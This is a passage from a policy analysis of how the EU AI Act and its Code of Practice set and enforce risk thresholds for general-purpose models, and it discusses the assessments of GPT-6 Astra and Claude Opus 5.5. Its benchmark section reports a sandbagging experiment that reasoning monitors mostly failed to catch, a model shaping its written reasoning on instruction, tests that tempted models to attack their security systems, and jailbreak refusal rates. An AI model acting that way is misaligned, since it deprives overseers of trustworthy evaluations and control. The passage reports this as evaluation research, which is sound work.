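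In the ransomware scenario, the nine human experts and the simulated experts gave similar probabilities, differing by 6% on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total loss could be more than ten times as high. For many thresholds, whether the model passes would therefore depend on which group's estimate was used.

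Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Attackers rarely publish information about failed attempts, and victims often keep successful ones quiet. Neither set of tests measures social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although phishing depends on it. The team also assumed that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so the results describe the risk before safeguards. A provider deciding whether to release a model needs to know the risk that remains after them.

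Even so, the work is useful for comparing scenarios and finding which assumptions matter most. An expert who thinks the phishing estimate is too high can point to the factor that seems wrong, which is hard to do with a rating of "high". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends a similar approach using Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as new evidence arrives.

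*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tries to derive a common limit for different companies. For misuse, it bases the limit on expected harm, separating the harm that would happen anyway from the harm that AI adds. The method looks usable for cyberattacks. The paper applies the same structure to biological weapons but concludes that there is too little evidence to support a number. This is a serious limitation for the Code, because a biological attack is among the risks for which a reliable limit would be most valuable.

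### Certifying a maximum failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first set the number and that the developer then prove statistically that its product meets it. The paper mainly covers the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that brake a car automatically, and leaves the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem, but its proposal shows what a strict numerical test would require.

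In the first stage, the authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which that limit applies. For a braking system, these conditions could include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the camera. In the second stage, the developer takes many images of pedestrians, varies them randomly within those conditions, and measures how close the system comes to a wrong answer. A statistical formula turns the results into an upper bound on the failure rate. The system gets its certificate only if that bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

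The method doesn't require access to the system's internals, so an outside body could repeat the test. Researchers tried it on small neural networks whose failure rate they could calculate exactly, and its estimates were within 1% of the correct value. The estimates took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

Very low limits are hard to test, though. Levy and Perl give the example of aviation's limit of one in a billion, tested with 99% confidence, and say the developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance with a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. The standard version of that formula requires about 2.3 billion billion samples, even if none shows a failure. Testing them would take more than 70,000 years at a million per second. A less conservative method that counts failures would still require about 4.6 billion tests with no failures. A limit of one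 in 1,000 is much more realistic to test, but few people would accept it for a disaster.

The method is also harder to apply to language models. It assumes that certain scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), but they often don't when researchers add random typing errors to text. In one such experiment the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but there is no formal guarantee when the assumption fails. Levy and Perl also cite research in which small changes to the form of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying in 5–20% of cases.

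The more important limitation for systemic risk is that the certificate covers accidental errors but not malicious attacks. A criminal keeps rewording a request until something works, rather than varying it at random. A model that wrongly answers one in 10,000 rewordings of a dangerous request may look very reliable in a random sample and still fail against someone who can automate the search. The braking example was also only an illustration, and Levy and Perl have not yet tested it on a deployed system.

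### Berkeley's intolerable-risk thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, discusses what such thresholds should look like. It draws on two meetings in late 2024 with people from universities, industry, civil society and government. Because data on new capabilities will remain limited, the paper recommends aiming for good thresholds instead of waiting for perfect ones. It includes discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks, so it covers more than the Code's four specified risks.

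*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a related Berkeley guide, focuses more on how companies use these limits. It advises developers to set risk-tolerance thresholds, check them before each major decision to go ahead, and keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure. As an example of a limit, it quotes the American standards agency NIST, which recommends that development and deployment stop if "catastrophic risks are present" until the developer can manage them.

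That rule avoids stating a number, but a company still has to decide when a catastrophic risk is "present". Almost any advanced model has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so to apply the rule the company must take "present" to mean a probability above some level, even if it never states that level.

### The dispute over numbers

Critics of numerical limits first point to the lack of base rates, the records of how often something has happened before. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains why this is a problem for the Act's definition of risk, though it discusses AI systems and not general-purpose models. If an event has never occurred, a simple count of past cases gives it a probability of zero. A Bayesian analyst avoids this by starting with a reasonable guess and updating it as evidence comes in, but with little evidence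 the result mostly reflects the guess. A company that prefers simple counts also has a reason to collect less data, because harm it never records will appear to have a probability of zero.

The choice of event can change the result just as much. Suppose a chatbot causes serious harm in one conversation out of ten million. The risk per conversation sounds negligible, but a billion conversations a year would produce about 100 cases. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation produces the lowest classification. They recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which seems a sensible safeguard, although it also gives the regulator more figures that can be disputed.

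Unlike mechanical parts, attackers also adapt to new defences by looking for whatever weaknesses remain. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them but now increasingly just steals them. A risk model based on the older attacks would include the wrong steps and losses. Estimates can still be useful, but providers would have to revise them far more often than a nuclear operator does.

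A number can also look more reliable than it is. The €50 million a year in the hospital example rests on a guess of half a percentage point. A provider that wants to release its model could choose 0.3 points instead, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong. Koessler and colleagues accept that thresholds encourage artificially low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors, or asking separate people to estimate each step of an attack so that none of them can easily steer the total. Reporting the whole range would also keep a company from hiding its uncertainty behind a single figure.

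Harms to fundamental rights are harder to count because, even with perfect data, people may disagree about the unit. An EU court awarded €400 in damages to someone whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to another country. Multiplying that sum by a million users would give a poor measure of what mass surveillance does to a democracy. When the Commission assessed the likely effects of the Act, it said it could not put a monetary value on the impact on fundamental rights.

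Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking these harms by severity instead of pricing them, as courts do when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case. They also think severity generally comes before probability under the Act. That order keeps a rare disaster from dropping down the list the way the pathogen scenario did when the provider multiplied its scores. It also suits the recruitment example, where the provider could judge how serious it is to exclude people because of their names before estimating how many people this would affect.

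Human extinction raises the opposite problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes that its severity would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero would then make the expected harm infinite, so no model could pass. An authority could avoid this by limiting the probability of extinction directly, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures. It would still have to choose the limit, and nobody could measure whether a model meets it.

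Supporters of numerical limits reply that companies still decide how much risk to accept, even if they don't state a number. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model. The provider in the hospital example accepts an added loss of between €10 million and €200 million a year by going ahead, whether or not it writes this down. If it does, hospitals and regulators can at least object that the upper figure is too high.

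This reply works well against the objection that society shouldn't put a figure on acceptable harm, because every release does so implicitly, but it is weaker against the objection that the estimates are poor. A company that releases a model accepts the risk without necessarily knowing how large it is, and setting a limit doesn't improve the estimate. For common cybercrime, where losses are in money and incidents are frequent, a numerical limit with a stated range is probably already worth having. For biological weapons, a provider can state a limit but can't yet show convincingly that its model stays below it, so in practice the decision still depends on whether the model has reached a capability tier.

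## How is it decided that a model has reached a tier?

The provider itself decides whether its model has reached a tier, and the AI Office normally receives the results and reasoning by the day the model goes on the market.

### From test result to tier

Signatories of the Code of Practice start testing a model long before release. During development, they run lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points such as reaching a certain amount of training compute or adding a new group of users. If a result is worrying, they examine the model more closely. Whatever these tests show, they have to carry out the full assessment before release.

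In the hospital scenario, the provider would turn the steps of the attack into tasks. It might ask the model to find a flaw in record-keeping software, write a program that exploits it, and break into a simulated hospital network. Samwald and colleagues set three standards for such tests. The result must be accurate for the test itself, so the answers can't have been in the training data. It must also be evidence of how the model behaves outside the test. Other researchers must be able to reproduce it. The second standard is probably the hardest to meet, because a simulated hospital has no IT staff who might notice the intruder.

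Suppose the provider has defined its second cyber tier as succeeding in half of such attacks, and the model succeeds in 17 out of 40, or 42.5%. With only 40 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 58%, so the model's true success rate could well be above half, which would put it in the tier.

### The safety margin

Providers must therefore keep a safety margin, a distance below the limit that allows for errors and later changes. The Code names three things it has to take into account:

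- the source of the risk may change, for example because the model improves after the assessment
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers did not draw out everything the model can do, or because similar assessments have been wrong before
- the safeguards may fail, for example because users find a way around them

The Code gives no figure for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk. In the example, the provider could allow 15 percentage points for chance, 10 for abilities the testers missed and 5 for improvement after release. If it adds these up, it should treat the tier as reached at 20% instead of 50%. Adding is safer here than the alternative of taking the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives a margin of about 19 points and a line at 31%. The alternative assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way,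 but missed abilities and later improvements both make the model more dangerous than it looked. The model's 42.5% is over the line with either method.

A wide margin means the provider has to add safeguards earlier, and some of them will get in the way of legitimate users. But a provider that leaves the margin vague can shrink it when a result is inconvenient. The provider's report to the AI Office must give details of the margin and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Office can ask for more, which would help it spot a model that failed because of a software bug or refused to try.

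### What Measure 4.2 requires

Once a model has reached a tier, the provider must still decide whether the risk is acceptable with the safeguards in place. It must test those safeguards against people trying to defeat them, and the more its decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough the test should be. Its report must compare the risk with safeguards to the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. A large difference means the decision depends heavily on the safeguards.

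If the provider finds the risk acceptable, it may go ahead. If the risk is unacceptable, or the provider can reasonably foresee that it soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires three steps before it proceeds:

1. It keeps the model off the market, restricts it, withdraws it or recalls it, "as necessary".
2. It adds safety or security measures.
3. It identifies and analyses the risks again and makes a new acceptance decision.

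The words "as necessary" allow a provider to keep selling a model while restricting it through its licence or usage rules. The measure also sets no deadline for the new assessment. For a model that people can download, restriction and recall may achieve little, because the provider can't delete copies on other people's computers. A careful provider would therefore want a wider safety margin before releasing such a model.

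The Code doesn't specify who inside the company makes the final decision. One way to comply is to put the executives who run research or products in charge of managing the risk and have another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor their work. That executive must not also run the business that creates the risk. The provider has to tell the AI Office how it reached the decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

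### What the available benchmarks can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so it is the easiest way to check a model against a tier. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) examines how far authorities could rely on such tests. Vanschoren wrote it for the Joint Research Centre while the Code was still in its third draft, and it does not represent the Commission's position. The study is about which models should count as having systemic risk, not whether a model has reached a provider's tier, but both decisions depend on what a benchmark score can prove.

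Vanschoren proposes two triggers for classifying a model. The first is high general capability, which ordinary benchmarks measure. The second is a demonstrated tendency towards specific harms, which safety benchmarks measure by checking, for example, whether the model answers dangerous requests. He wants both because a very capable model may show little tendency towards harm, while a weaker one may still help with a cyberattack. He recommends a "combination" of the triggers but doesn't say whether one alone could be enough.

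One proposal would test models in two stages because thorough safety testing is expensive. Every general-purpose model would first take cheap tests of general capability and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed a minimum score, or that companies intend for sensitive areas such as medical diagnosis, would then take detailed tests for particular risks. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the minimum score.

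This would save money, but it is in tension with Vanschoren's own warning about weaker models. A model with modest general scores and unusual skill in biology could pass the first stage without taking a biological test, unless its developer intended it for a sensitive use. Adding one short test for weapons and one for cyberattacks to the first stage would reduce the problem.

He also finds that the benchmarks themselves are uneven.

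| Risk | State of the benchmarks in 2025 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Quite mature | Meta's CyberSecEval, a broad set of security tests |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Several efforts under way | Tests of biological knowledge |
| Harmful manipulation | Early | MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to talk another into sending money |
| Loss of control | Early | METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete on its own |

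The last two examples are only indirect measures of the risks they stand for. Persuading a machine to pay is different from persuading a voter, and a model that can work alone for hours may still stop when someone tells it to. Vanschoren adds that many safety benchmarks cover only narrow topics, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He also thinks experts should probably update the benchmarks every six months, as others had recommended for capability tests.

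### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

Even the more mature cyber tests became outdated quickly, as OpenAI found when it assessed GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level.

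Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published flaw from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

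OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack real software in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that that copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

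The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Different test conditions may explain part of the difference from OpenAI's results, since OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. Even so, two successes in OpenAI's own laboratory don't strictly prove that the model can attack "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

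It then had to decide whether it could release the model safely. OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. It based its decision mainly on the following evidence and safeguards:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Astra never tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases.
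- Automatic monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it.
- Only a small group of testers initially gets the most advanced cyber functions.

OpenAI needed several layers of safeguards because refusals alone would clearly not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of avoiding refusal, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This estimate is rough because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI chose unusually difficult requests for the test.

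After a recommendation from OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, users could have it review code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked it from creating attacks for the time being. OpenAI thus released a model at its top tier with restrictions. This resembles the sequence in Measure 4.2, although "Critical" is OpenAI's own label and has no legal meaning under the Act.

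Monitoring is probably the weakest part of the case for release. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra could follow instructions about what to include in its written reasoning in 93% of cases, up from 48%. The institute had limited time and did not test whether the model evades monitors. OpenAI answered that Astra is less likely to break safety rules and showed no sign of hiding complex reasoning in innocent-looking text. This evidence is reasonable, but most of it comes from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

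### Claude Opus 5.5 and the threshold it did not reach

The same month, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, and it released the model. The judgement about CB-1 is easier to support, because a few strong results can show that a model has an ability. To show that a model lacks one, testers have to try hard to draw it out and fail, and even then a better team might have succeeded.

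Comparing a model with an earlier one can make that second half easier to support. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, notes that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This saves work, but as with the weapons tier in METR's template, any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the next.

OpenAI faced a similar question about Astra and biology. It treated the model as "High", the level below "Critical", because Astra stayed below the provisional limits in all four of OpenAI's current tests for "Critical". The closest result was on a test of predicting whether altered virus shells would work, where Astra scored 0.528 and the limit was 0.600. Adding a safety margin of 0.1 would have put that score above the limit. One such result wouldn't settle the level, but whether a model exceeds a limit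 can depend on the size of the margin, which nobody has fixed in advance.

Anthropic also restricts models instead of withholding them. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two forms of a single model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use and won't perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

### Why a low score may not mean low risk

A test may understate what a model can do, for example because the model refuses to answer some questions. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is somewhere between these two scores, which fall on opposite sides of the limit. Testers can narrow the range by using a version of the model without refusal training. They can also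 give the model better tools, more computing power and more time. The Code requires testers to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, and to reproduce the tools and software that people are likely to use with it.

A benchmark is saturated when most new models score close to 100% on it. It can still show that a weak model lacks an ability, but it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. OpenAI retired two older cyber tests for this reason and is considering retiring two biology tests. But a new test has no track record, so someone has to guess where its limit should be. OpenAI set the limits for three of its new biology tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

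Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, or even do badly on purpose. To study this, OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these cases, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. The experiment isn't evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it does mean that a lack of warning signs in a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model isn't underperforming on purpose.

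A model can become more capable after its assessment. Its provider may train it further or let it use more computing power for each answer, and customers may connect it to new tools. If the provider makes a deliberate change that undermines its case for accepting the risk, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant about a model has changed. Capability gains that customers discover are harder to catch because they can happen at any time.

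### Checking the provider's tests

The Code requires providers to involve outside evaluators before release, which can reduce the reliance on self-testing. A provider can go without them only if its model falls under the exemption for similarly safe models, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, it has to treat the missing check as an additional uncertainty, which should mean a wider safety margin.

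After release, providers must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Providers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

The Code defines independence as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. It doesn't say how much of an evaluator's income may come from one company before the evaluator counts as dependent. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026. The Office had presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July. They generally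 welcomed it but raised concerns and suggested clarifications, including on the criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The Office says these are its current views and may change.

A scoring system would make it harder for a provider to choose a friendly or inexperienced evaluator, but it wouldn't give a good evaluator more time or access. The UK institute, for example, could not complete its tests of how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent.

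The AI Office plans to discuss a more ambitious approach, "embedded evaluation", at an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes it as giving qualified outsiders access similar to an employee's for an extended period. They could see a provider's internal models, talk to its staff and read its documents. This would let them check how the provider chose its tests and whether it left out unfavourable results, which is almost impossible for someone who receives a finished model for a few weeks.

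Evaluators who work inside a company for months may come to see things as its staff do, or hope for a job there, so the AI Office is asking experts about cooling-off periods and rotating the individuals involved. It is also asking who should grade embedded evaluators, what they may publish, and on what grounds a provider could delay or redact their findings. These are so far only questions for a workshop, and the Code does not require providers to admit embedded evaluators.

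## Who has the authority to decide that a risk is unacceptable?

Outside evaluators can find mistakes in a provider's tests, but they can't decide how much risk the public should have to accept. EU judges drew this distinction in two 2002 cases about antibiotics in animal feed.

### Scientists and public institutions in the antibiotics cases

Farmers used to mix certain antibiotics into feed to make their animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council, made up of the member states' governments, withdrew the authorisation for four of these antibiotics. The same drugs could treat infections in people, and the Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant and that this resistance would spread to humans. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the ban (case T-13/99), as did Alpharma, the largest supplier of bacitracin zinc in the European Economic Area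 (case T-70/99).

Pfizer could cite the EU's own scientists against the Council's ban on virginiamycin. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, a scientific committee on animal nutrition examined the drug after Denmark had banned it and found no immediate risk to public health there. The committee added that a full assessment was impossible without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats. The committee replied that the study contained nothing new, but the Council still banned the drug.

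The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a case summary from the UN Environment Programme. The judges held that the committee's role was to advise, that its members had no democratic legitimacy or political responsibilities, and that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority".

In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance said that experts assess the risk and public institutions determine the level that "in their judgment is no longer acceptable for society". The court described this level as a critical threshold for the probability and seriousness of harm. The AI Act also defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

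The institutions must normally have independent experts carry out as thorough a risk assessment as possible, and they cannot act on pure conjecture or insist on zero risk. Under the precautionary principle, they may act before the science is complete. Segnana notes that if they depart from their scientific committee's opinion, they must give reasons of at least the same scientific standard. In deciding what is unacceptable, they can consider how severe and widespread the harm would be, whether it is reversible, and whether it might appear only later. Judges intervene only if the institutions made a manifest error, misused their powers or clearly exceeded their discretion.

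### How far the judgments carry over to the AI Act

Some of the reasoning in the antibiotics cases fits general-purpose AI well. The treaty rule behind those cases required a high level of protection for human health, which the Court of First Instance said did not have to be the highest technically possible. Article 1 of the Act also aims for "a high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the copy in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws.

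The judges also rejected Pfizer's argument that Danish hospitals had treated the relevant infections successfully, because the institutions had to assess the risk for the whole Community and because resistance to antibiotics is virtually irreversible once it develops. The same reasoning would apply to a model that anyone can download. If hospitals in one country had fended off every attack so far, this wouldn't show that the whole Union was safe. Nobody could take back the copies that people had already downloaded, either.

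The institutional arrangements are quite different, though.

| | Antibiotics in feed, 1998 | General-purpose AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Scientific committees that advise the institutions | The provider, in many cases with outside evaluators |
| Who first decides whether it is acceptable | Public institutions | The provider |
| Public permission before sale | Required | Not required |
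| How the institutions intervene | A regulation that applies to everyone | Measures requested from one provider |

Neither judgment concerned a company's own view of acceptable risk. The court compared scientists with public institutions. A provider is neither, because it has expertise but is not independent or elected.

The judgments support the Commission's authority to overrule a provider, even one backed by respected scientists. They don't establish that provider-set criteria are unlawful, because the court ruled on what the institutions may do once they decide to act and didn't require them to set a limit in advance. EU product law often lets manufacturers make the first judgement about safety, subject to public checks.

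The Commission will probably face somewhat closer scrutiny than the Council did. The Council was making law in agricultural policy, where it had broad political discretion, and the court held that companies had no right to a hearing in such a procedure. A company does have that right when an authority acts against it individually. The science is also less settled for some of the harms that the AI Act covers. Researchers can test a laboratory rat for resistant bacteria, but they have no comparable way to show that a chatbot is eroding trust in elections.

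### How the Code divides the decision

The Code of Practice gives the provider both jobs that the court had separated. The provider tests the model and estimates the risk, and it also sets and justifies the criteria for accepting that risk. The AI Office then judges whether the criteria and the justification are adequate. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the Office receives the provider's report before release. However, the provider can release the model without the Office's approval.

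Judging whether criteria are adequate is a weaker power than setting them. Suppose one provider accepts up to €20 million a year in added losses to hospitals from its model, and another accepts up to €100 million. If both give careful reasons, the Office could find both justifications adequate, even though the second provider tolerates five times as much risk. To reject the higher figure, the Office would need its own view of how much loss is unacceptable.

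The Office may also struggle to see that the two companies differ. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the current requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks and report them to the Office. Their methods, baselines and reporting formats vary, which makes the results hard to compare. Providers also address special access programmes, which give trusted users abilities that the public version lacks, less consistently.

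The Office has narrowed this discretion on one point. Some companies want to judge a new model only by how much risk it adds to that of models already available. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German article on the signatories' taskforce meeting of July 2026, the Office said that companies may use such marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. A company therefore can't justify a release merely by saying that a competitor has already released something just as dangerous. The Office has thus publicly decided which reasons count, though without setting a numerical threshold.

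A provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, can choose its method more freely but still has to satisfy the Commission. GovAI notes that the Code informs how the Commission assesses these alternative methods, so a non-signatory with much looser criteria than its competitors would probably have to explain the difference.

Carey sees this as part of a wider shift towards co-regulation, in which public bodies and companies deliberately share the work of writing and enforcing rules. He argues that the Act delegates key decisions about the content of systemic risk to private actors, and that it gives the appearance of regulatory action while leaving open which risks exist and how far they extend. He is right about the first decision, which the provider makes. Whether the delegation goes further depends on how the Commission uses its powers to overrule that decision.

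### Who decides inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code covers the people at a provider who are responsible for systemic risk. In October 2026, the European Commission's digital department published a detailed interpretation of it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The paper concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification. That measure requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance.

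In the hospital example, the executive in charge of the model could own the risk, and a chief risk officer could handle support and monitoring. Auditors would provide assurance by checking whether these arrangements work, and a board committee would oversee everyone. If the executive wanted to release the model despite a worrying test, at least three other people or groups would have a duty to look at the decision.

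Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk officer with no budget for tests could hardly challenge a product team with hundreds of engineers. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. The report interprets Measures 8.1 to 8.3 by their wording, context and purpose, and compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then sets priorities for each measure and adds a checklist for Measure 8.1.

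Clear responsibilities reduce the chance that a company releases a dangerous model because everyone assumed someone else had checked it. They also give the AI Office a person to question. But the board and the executives work for the company, so even an excellent internal process can only show that the company followed its own criteria. The patients who would bear the risk have no say in that process.

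### From information request to fine

Articles 91 to 93 let the Commission check and overrule a provider, and Article 101 lets it impose fines. The Commission does not have to use all of these powers, but using one can produce evidence for the next.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information and the deadline, and warn of possible fines. In the hospital case, the Commission might ask for the complete results of the cyber tests, the calculation behind the safety margin and the minutes of the meeting where the release was approved.

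Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at Union level. A qualified alert from the Scientific Panel can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. It could then repeat the hospital attack with its own private tests to see whether the safeguards hold.

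Article 93 contains the measures. In the official text published as AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the Union
- mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern"
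- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it

The Act doesn't define "serious and substantiated concern". The antibiotics judgments are a plausible guide, because the court accepted measures based on incomplete evidence but not on conjecture. If the Office's experts got past the safeguards in 12 of 40 attempts and then broke into a simulated hospital, the concern would surely be substantiated. A blog post predicting that somebody might do so would not be enough. The Office must also evaluate the model before it can request mitigation, even if the provider's own report is alarming.

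The list requires an evaluation before the Commission can request mitigation, but not before it can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, even though these are more drastic. On a literal reading, the Commission could have a model taken off the market on less evidence than it needs to request a filter. Judges would probably prevent this through the principle of proportionality, which the court in *Alpharma* described as requiring the least onerous of several suitable measures. The Commission would then have to explain why better safeguards would not be enough before it turned to a recall. It might still be able to do so in an emergency, for example if attackers were already using the model and no filter could stop them.

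Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For example, a company might promise to give its most advanced cyber functions only to users whose identity it has checked. Agreeing on commitments is faster than a dispute and lets the company propose a safeguard it knows how to build, but outsiders might struggle to judge whether the Commission had asked for enough.

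In the AI Act Service Desk's text, Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The Commission can also fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring an information request, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

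According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the AI Office must inform the AI Board of any measure it takes under these provisions. The member states therefore learn of these measures, but the Commission still makes the decision.

### Would an Article 93 measure set the unacceptable level?

If the Commission required a provider to withdraw a model because of its risk to hospitals, it would in effect have decided that this risk was unacceptable. It would have overruled the provider's own criteria, and the provider could not avoid the withdrawal by showing that it had followed them correctly. Once the reasons became known, other companies would check how close their own models came to warranting withdrawal.

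However, the decision would show only that one level of risk was unacceptable in one case. Suppose the Commission acted against a model that it expected to add €200 million a year in losses. That would establish that €200 million was too much in those circumstances, but not whether €100 million was acceptable, or whether €200 million might be acceptable for a model with much greater benefits. The Commission might not estimate the losses at all, since Article 93 doesn't require it to give a probability or a severity.

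A request for mitigation would be weaker evidence than a withdrawal that the Commission considers a risk unacceptable. To make the request, the Commission needs a serious concern about a systemic risk, but it doesn't have to find that the risk exceeds some maximum. It could request a filter because the filter is cheap, and tolerate the same risk if the filter were expensive. This resembles the middle range in the "as low as reasonably practicable" approach, where an operator has to make reasonable improvements even though the risk is below the upper limit.

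Binding commitments are even harder to interpret, because the risk that remains after a settlement depends partly on what the provider was willing to offer. A competitor couldn't safely assume that the same safeguards would satisfy the Commission a year later, when models will be more capable. Inaction doesn't mean approval either, because the Office may not have examined the model yet.

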